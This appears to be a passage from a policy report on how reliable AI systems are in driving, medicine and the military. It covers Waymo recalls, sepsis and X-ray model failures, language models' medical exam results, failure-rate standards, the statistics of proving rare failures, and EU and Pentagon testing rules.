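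Waymo's fix for construction zones also failed. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June with software that was supposed to recognise these zones better. Later in the year, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

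One of these involves police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision that prompted it, in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The public account is too short to establish the cause, but the collision resembles the Cruise one, in which the car lost track of a person and then acted as if she were no longer there.

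### Safer on average

Waymo claims that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports these figures and adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. Waymo also claims a fivefold reduction in all crashes with injuries.

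*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85 per cent lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes with injured pedestrians was 92 per cent lower. Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, although the crash reports they used are public. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the rate per million miles is falling.

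These figures and the recalls can both be right, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Let $w$ be the share of miles in unusual conditions, such as floods and lane closures. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the car's crash rates in ordinary and unusual conditions, each divided by the human rate. If the human rate is the same in both, the car's overall rate relative to people is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_1 + w\,r_2$$

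In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car crashes at a fifth of the human rate in ordinary conditions and 50 times the human rate in unusual ones. If one mile in 1,000 is unusual, its overall crash rate relative to the human rate, $R$, is about 0.25, so it has 75 per cent fewer crashes than people. If the company expands into places where one mile in 100 is unusual, $R$ rises to about 0.70 and most of the advantage disappears, although the software is the same. This is why a crash rate from city streets doesn't carry over to freeways or to a rainy season.

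Crash rates also leave out anything that ends without a crash. Waymo says the school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it does not appear in the figures. In one Austin case, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In January 2026, a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. This appears in the statistics as one minor injury, but NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

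Self-driving cars that share software can also all make the same mistake, whereas a tired driver who misses a closure sign makes that mistake in only one car. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars running the same software drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Insurers can bear many small independent risks more easily than one that every car shares. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since Waymo can update the whole fleet within days if it has found the right cause.

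Human drivers also drive into floods and pass stopped school buses, so these failures don't show that people would be safer with human drivers. The available evidence suggests that passengers and pedestrians in Waymo's cities are safer from injury with Waymo's cars than with average human drivers. The evidence on deaths is weaker because they are so rare that measuring them takes far more miles.

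### What remote assistance adds

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain, remote staff can help. Cummings argues that for this reason no company operates a true self-driving car, and that any claim that AI drives better than people is false. She is right that the crash figures measure the software and remote staff together. The figures therefore show how often the whole service hits people, which is what matters to a pedestrian, but they are a poor guide to how the software would perform alone.

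Remote assistants can help only if the car contacts them in time. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the collision, when it was already pulling over with the woman underneath. Koopman thinks Cruise may have designed the taxi to clear the road quickly because the company had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars blocking traffic.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did, then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

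In this case the situation was uncertain, and the car safely stayed stopped while it waited for the remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Waymo's remedy for construction zones allows for more remote assistance, which should help when a car is stuck, but each added question is another chance for a wrong answer. A better rule for a car stopped beside a school bus might be to wait whenever the assistant's answer conflicts with what the camera shows.

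### Sepsis, pneumonia and COVID-19

Failures in medical programs are harder to notice than those of self-driving cars. The best-known case is a sepsis warning program sold by Epic, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the program on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

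Wong and colleagues measured Epic's sepsis program by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the program raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, of which about 12 per cent involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight patients for every case found. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or about two-thirds.

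The study shows that the program did badly at one hospital, but not why. Researchers came closer to a cause in two earlier studies of X-ray classifiers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the National Institutes of Health X-rays. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

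The network had an easy shortcut available, which was to identify which of the two hospital systems an X-ray came from. A separate network could do this in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Zech and colleagues then calculated that a program would reach an AUC of 0.861 if it ranked X-rays only by how common pneumonia was at the hospital they came from. A program could therefore get most of an impressive score without detecting any signs of pneumonia, although this does not prove that the trained network made full use of the shortcut.

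During the pandemic, many teams trained programs to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive pictures from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a program could score well by recognizing the source of a picture instead of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out pictures from the same sources, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on pictures from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that affected the answer often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the printed letters that mark a patient's left or right side. These letters differ between hospitals, so they were a clue to where the picture came from.

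### Exam questions with the answer or picture changed

Newer medical systems are mostly general language models, and developers often advertise them by their scores on medical exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while a model that picks the option most often associated with the symptoms will choose one of the wrong ones.

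All six models did worse on the 68 questions that clinicians had approved for the test. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, at 8.8 and 16.2 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 38.2. The smallest loss is only six questions, which is weak evidence by itself, but the largest is much too big to be due to chance. The new option is also awkward, and test-takers tend to avoid it, so scores from doctors on the altered questions would have made the result easier to interpret. Still, the reasoning models' smaller losses fit the view that the weakness comes partly from answering by association.

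*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) altered the pictures instead. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered about 81 per cent of picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the pictures and about 68 per cent without them. Some of the answers without pictures are legitimate, because the text of a question often describes the patient in detail. The team therefore selected 175 questions that could not be answered without the picture. GPT-5 still got about 38 per cent of those right with no picture, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. It may have remembered some questions from its training text, or found hints in the answer options.

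In another test, the researchers kept the text the same but replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 83 to 52 per cent, and the model often followed the familiar wording when the picture contradicted it. This result is more worrying for hospitals, because a scan matters most when it contradicts what the notes suggest. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and do not show how far newer models have the same fault.

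### Trials with clinicians and patients

A hospital cannot tell from a language model's exam score how well people will do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult a language model, and a control group used whatever methods they normally would. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and did not always accept the models' correct suggestions.

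Results were better where the system didn't depend on a patient knowing what to ask. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert if it found a likely mistake. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. The evidence comes from routine care, but OpenAI took part in the study, which did not find a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes.

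The strongest favourable result comes from image recognition. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI, while in the other group an AI program marked suspicious areas and sent only the riskier scans to a second radiologist. Final results in 2026 showed that screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not raise more false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

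MASAI is compatible with the X-ray studies because screening is a narrow task with standard pictures, the program had been developed for it, and a radiologist still read every scan. The trial measured cancers instead of agreement with a label, so a shortcut like the printed letters would have shown up as missed tumours. A clinic with different machines or patients would still need to do its own check.

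### How each field learns of its failures

The public hears about driving failures quickly, often because someone filmed them. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo passing a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. By mid-November, Waymo had updated its cars. NHTSA relies on such reports because it does not approve new driving systems in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards.

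Companies can slow this down by not sharing what they know about accidents. More than 100 people at Cruise already knew about the dragging when the company first met with regulators and the press, yet its first two written reports to NHTSA left it out. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision, in part because officials believed the company had not told them about the dragging. Cummings adds that companies do not share accident reports with one another, whereas airlines did when automation was new to aviation.

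When Epic's program misses a case of sepsis, people nearby are unlikely to notice, because the patient was already ill and no alert appeared. No public register lists each missed case the way federal records list each reported crash of a driverless car. Hundreds of hospitals were using the program when Wong and colleagues tested it. Their results appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the last patient in the data was admitted.

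Failure rates are better measured in medicine than for self-driving cars. Wong and colleagues could calculate the share of cases missed because they had records of every hospital stay, including those in which nothing went wrong. Waymo's recall filing reports 12 citations for passing school buses but not the number of buses for which its cars stopped correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the fault occurred.

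## How much reliability can be shown before deployment

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis program only after hospitals had adopted it. Aircraft and car makers must provide evidence about failures before they sell anything, and their industries have decided roughly how rare those failures must be.

### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards assign functions to levels by how much harm a failure could do, and each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. In aviation, according to Lohn, these rates run from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. Automotive standards start at about one in a million hours, and their strictest level is slightly less demanding than aviation's. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, also has levels for equipment that runs only occasionally, from one failure in ten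 uses to one in 10,000.

These rates indicate the size of the task and are not a pass-or-fail test for software. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, describes working out the probability that a single software function will fail as "difficult at best". In practice, engineers reach a level largely by following a prescribed process of design, review and testing.

In cars, the safety level a part must meet depends on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can keep control. A failure that could kill someone in a common situation gets level B if drivers can easily control it, C if most drivers can, and D, the strictest, if control is difficult or impossible. The same part therefore has to meet a stricter level in a car with no driver.

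### Seven nines

Suppose a camera system classifies $f$ images a second and every misread image counts as a failure. To keep failures below $r$ per hour, the chance of an error on each image can be at most

$$p = \frac{r}{3600\,f}$$

A classifier that processes ten images a second needs an accuracy of about 0.99999997 to meet even the lowest aviation level, one failure in a thousand hours. The lowest automotive level allows only a thousandth as many errors. The top-ranked label from the best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 was wrong for more than one image in ten. Lohn points out that these classifiers could have met the lowest aviation level only by waiting more than 100 hours between images.

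This calculation overstates the accuracy a car needs, because one misread image rarely causes a crash. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in dozens of images, and the car can brake if it recognises her in some of them. If a network missed her in one image in ten and the misses were independent, it would miss her in ten consecutive images only once in ten billion attempts. But misses in real video come in runs, so the accuracy a car needs depends on how much its errors cluster.

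AI systems have improved enormously since 2020, but they still find it much harder to do something reliably than to do it at all. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. For 80 per cent success, the length dropped to about three hours. (METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

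METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. A curve through 50 per cent success at 16 hours and 80 per cent at three hours reaches 99 per cent for tasks of about four minutes and 99.9 per cent for tasks of about 14 seconds. Two measurements cannot support a forecast that far beyond them, and a failed programming task is not a safety failure. But even 99.9 per cent success means one failure in a thousand attempts, so the length of the longest task a model can complete is a poor guide to whether it meets a safety standard.

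### Redundancy and shared mistakes

A system can be more reliable than its parts. For example, automotive engineers may build a level D function from two level B components if the components are independent. Suppose a car has two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and it brakes when either detects somebody. If their errors are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in 100 million.

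Now suppose a share $\beta$ of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both. With $p$ for the chance that one detector misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

If only 5 per cent of misses have a shared cause, the car misses about one pedestrian in 200,000, which is 500 times worse than before. Learned components can easily fail for the same reason. Two networks trained on the same pictures have the same gaps in their training data and can learn the same shortcut. A camera network and a radar network use different sensors, but if their training data came from the same drives, neither was trained on situations that those drives left out.

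Human backups can also fail together. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that disabled traffic signals. Some Waymo cars froze in the streets with their hazard lights on, and the remote staff who normally help appear to have been overwhelmed because the failures were so sudden and widespread. A staffing plan that assumed cars would get stuck one at a time would not have provided enough people.

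### Three divided by the rate

If a system has run for $T$ hours without a failure, how low can we say its failure rate is? Assume that failures are independent and come at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-rT}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $r$, the test has to be long enough that a system with rate $r$ would get through it without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

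$$e^{-rT} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to meet the requirement in the middle row. A single failure raises the requirement from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$. A system that is only just good enough is also likely to fail the test. A system whose true failure rate is half of $r$ would complete it without a failure only 22 per cent of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of $r$ would do so 74 per cent of the time.

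In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths (or fatal crashes, depending on the count) per 100 million miles, so by the same rule a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. They calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crashes covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of that distance, so its evidence is stronger on injuries than on deaths.

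The rule also shows how much the reliability claimed for a redundant system can depend on assuming that its parts fail independently. Engineers need about 30,000 pedestrians to check that one detector misses at most one in 10,000. If two such detectors fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100 million. Checking that figure directly would take 300 million pedestrians. Testing the detectors separately takes thousands of times fewer, but it cannot reveal a cause of failure that they share.

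### When the result lapses

The $3/r$ rule assumes that a system fails at the same rate in use as in the test. Suppose a car drives three million hours without a failure, all on dry roads. Its maker then sells it in a place where 1 per cent of driving hours are wet, and on wet roads the car fails once in a thousand hours. Its overall failure rate there is at least one in 100,000 hours, ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish. More dry hours would not have revealed this. The racing drones are a real example of a result that stopped holding when conditions changed, since they beat a champion and then lost on a slightly altered track.

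Strictly, a changed model also starts with no test hours of its own. Companies can argue that an update is small enough for the old hours to count, but they can be wrong. A routine Waymo release in August 2025 led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The argument is weaker still for a retrained network, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same design, data and test score could fail in very different ways.

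### Writing down the conditions

A safety claim needs a stated scope. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for every claim. The scope of that argument is set by the operational design domain, the conditions in which the product is designed to operate. The claim that a car reliably detects pedestrians cannot be tested until someone specifies the speeds, light and weather it covers. The developer also has to consider what happens when the car leaves those conditions.

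The National Academies give the example of a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car has to detect whether these conditions hold. It can get its position from GPS, but it needs a camera to check for daylight, fog and rain. A learned program that interprets the camera's images will also make mistakes, and some of them will leave the car driving in conditions in which nobody has tested it. To train the program, engineers try to "surround" the permitted conditions with examples that lie just outside them. They then have to choose a threshold that detects nearly every departure from those conditions without constantly stopping the car.

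The report recommends dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as merging onto an expressway or turning right across a crosswalk. Engineers set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm, and collect training data until the system meets them. Separate targets prevent good results in common situations from hiding bad results in rare ones. A separate team gathers the test data and alters backgrounds or other irrelevant details to check whether the system relies on shortcuts. Several teams can also write the requirements independently. If their lists largely agree, this suggests the lists are sound.

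The approach makes a test more informative but also longer. Showing that the failure rate is below $r$ in each of 1,000 scenarios takes $3/r$ hours per scenario. Engineers can save some of that time by staging rare scenarios instead of waiting for them.

Engineers cannot test a system on a scenario that nobody has imagined. A system in an open world needs to detect new kinds of object, but the National Academies call collecting examples of them "paradoxical", because engineers who have such examples will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer new. Engineers can hold some examples back, measure how detection of these improves as they train the system on more of the others, and extrapolate. The estimate is valid only if the examples they have collected resemble the new objects that the system will meet later. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption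 before deployment, and that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

### Evidence from use

If some assumptions can be checked only in use, a developer can start collecting evidence there before the system has any control. In shadow mode, a program receives real inputs while its answers have no effect on the vehicle. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate count of successes and failures for each situation in the operational design domain. With $s$ successes and $f$ failures, their estimate of the success rate and their measure of uncertainty are

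$$\hat p = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{s+f+2}$$

They tried this on an object detector, using a public collection of labelled road images in place of field data. The table shows the detector's results for detecting people.

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
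| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

An engineer who saw only the first row would have a precise figure but wouldn't know that the detector missed most people in fog. The fog result comes from only 22 people, so if the misses were independent, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 8 and 45 per cent. Even the top of that range is well below 65 per cent. The real range is probably wider, because several of these people may appear in the same picture. The test data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For that situation the method gives a success rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the engineer can conclude little except that more data is needed.

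The method depends on knowing the conditions. If the system is 80 per cent sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, even a small number of misplaced results visibly raised the estimate for fog. Failures are also harder to identify in real shadow mode than with labelled pictures. When a detector misses a person on the road, its output does not show that anyone was there, so another sensor or a human reviewer has to find the mistake.

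Shadow mode also provides evidence about only one version of a program, and military software may change faster than the evidence accumulates. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armies buy platforms over decades but must change the software on them within days or hours. They want research groups and industry to establish tests against adversaries by 2027 and to demonstrate incremental certification, which approves a system in steps as it changes, between 2027 and 2029. Incremental certification is easier for ordinary software, where engineers can often confine a change to one module, than for a neural network, where retraining may change every weight.

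Carchidi suggests that the US government consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for civilian systems that act on their own in changing circumstances. These would follow the Pentagon's nine-step technology readiness scale, whose middle steps are tests in increasingly realistic environments. He cites Cummings's argument that generative AI skipped those steps, whereas military drones went through 30 years of research and development. Such a scale would show buyers how far testing has progressed, but it would not shorten the tests.

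### Civil rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings, and the article lists backup plans and redundancy as ways to achieve this. It sets no maximum failure rate, and what counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards and the system's purpose.

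The duty does not apply yet because a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting system like Maven would fall outside it even in Europe.

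### Military rules and the 30-day target

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and further testing after changes to a system. But the directive concerns weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a person, as Maven did before the Minab strike, is largely outside its scope.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026) argues for a more modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, noting that people still disagree about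 what an autonomous weapon is.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones. A long failure-free trial under the intended conditions can therefore establish reliability but not robustness.

In a memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The department reasons that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow fielding, and it created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by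 law. The department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* presents removing these blockers as one of the strategy's main aims.

Some of this policy is defensible. Newer models often make fewer mistakes, so a long approval process can leave staff using a worse one. The memo also calls for continuous experiments with operators and feedback within days, which could expose faults that a laboratory test would miss. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the policy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, but agree that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal.

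Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May it raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing staff or facilities. It also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. They add that rushed testing can defeat the purpose of the target, because operators stop using a system once it has failed in ways nobody warned them about.

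Thirty days is 720 hours. By the $3/r$ rule, five copies of a system running nonstop in realistic conditions for that long could show that it fails less than once in a thousand hours. Showing that it fails less than once in a million hours would take about 4,200 copies. The thirty-day target therefore allows enough time to test an office assistant, where a person can correct most errors, but not enough to establish the failure rates that other industries require when lives depend on a system by testing alone.

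Observers disagree about whether the June memorandum restores the balance. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that it drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment but keeps the language on human accountability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to that work. Their criticism is partly unfair, because the memorandum gives the intelligence director and the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods of testing. However, it does not settle who must apply those methods to each system or what result would stop a deployment.

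As with the automotive levels, software should have to meet a stricter standard when a person has less chance to correct it. This would apply to military targeting if AI comes to initiate actions while people monitor them, as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine has foreseen since its revision in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

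### Physical test ranges

Cummings thinks governments should test military AI on physical ranges. Self-driving companies discovered their two most common kinds of crash only on real roads, and she warns that simulation alone could likewise miss a weapon's faults. Ranges are expensive, and she suggests that governments split the cost with companies and share the results with one another. She also wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop specific test protocols, because the United States has cut its AI testing workforce.

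The White House memorandum calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it. But the range appears in a plan for computing facilities, and the memorandum does not specify whether it would include roads, vehicles or weather.

A physical range cannot supply three million hours of testing either. Testing for 3,000 hours has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a thousand hours, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing one that occurs once in a million. A range is more useful for staging rare situations. Testers can cover a vehicle with branches, change the sensor's angle or park a school bus beside a military truck, and repeat the trial as often as they like. They would learn how the system fails in those situations, but they would still have to estimate how often each one arises in war.
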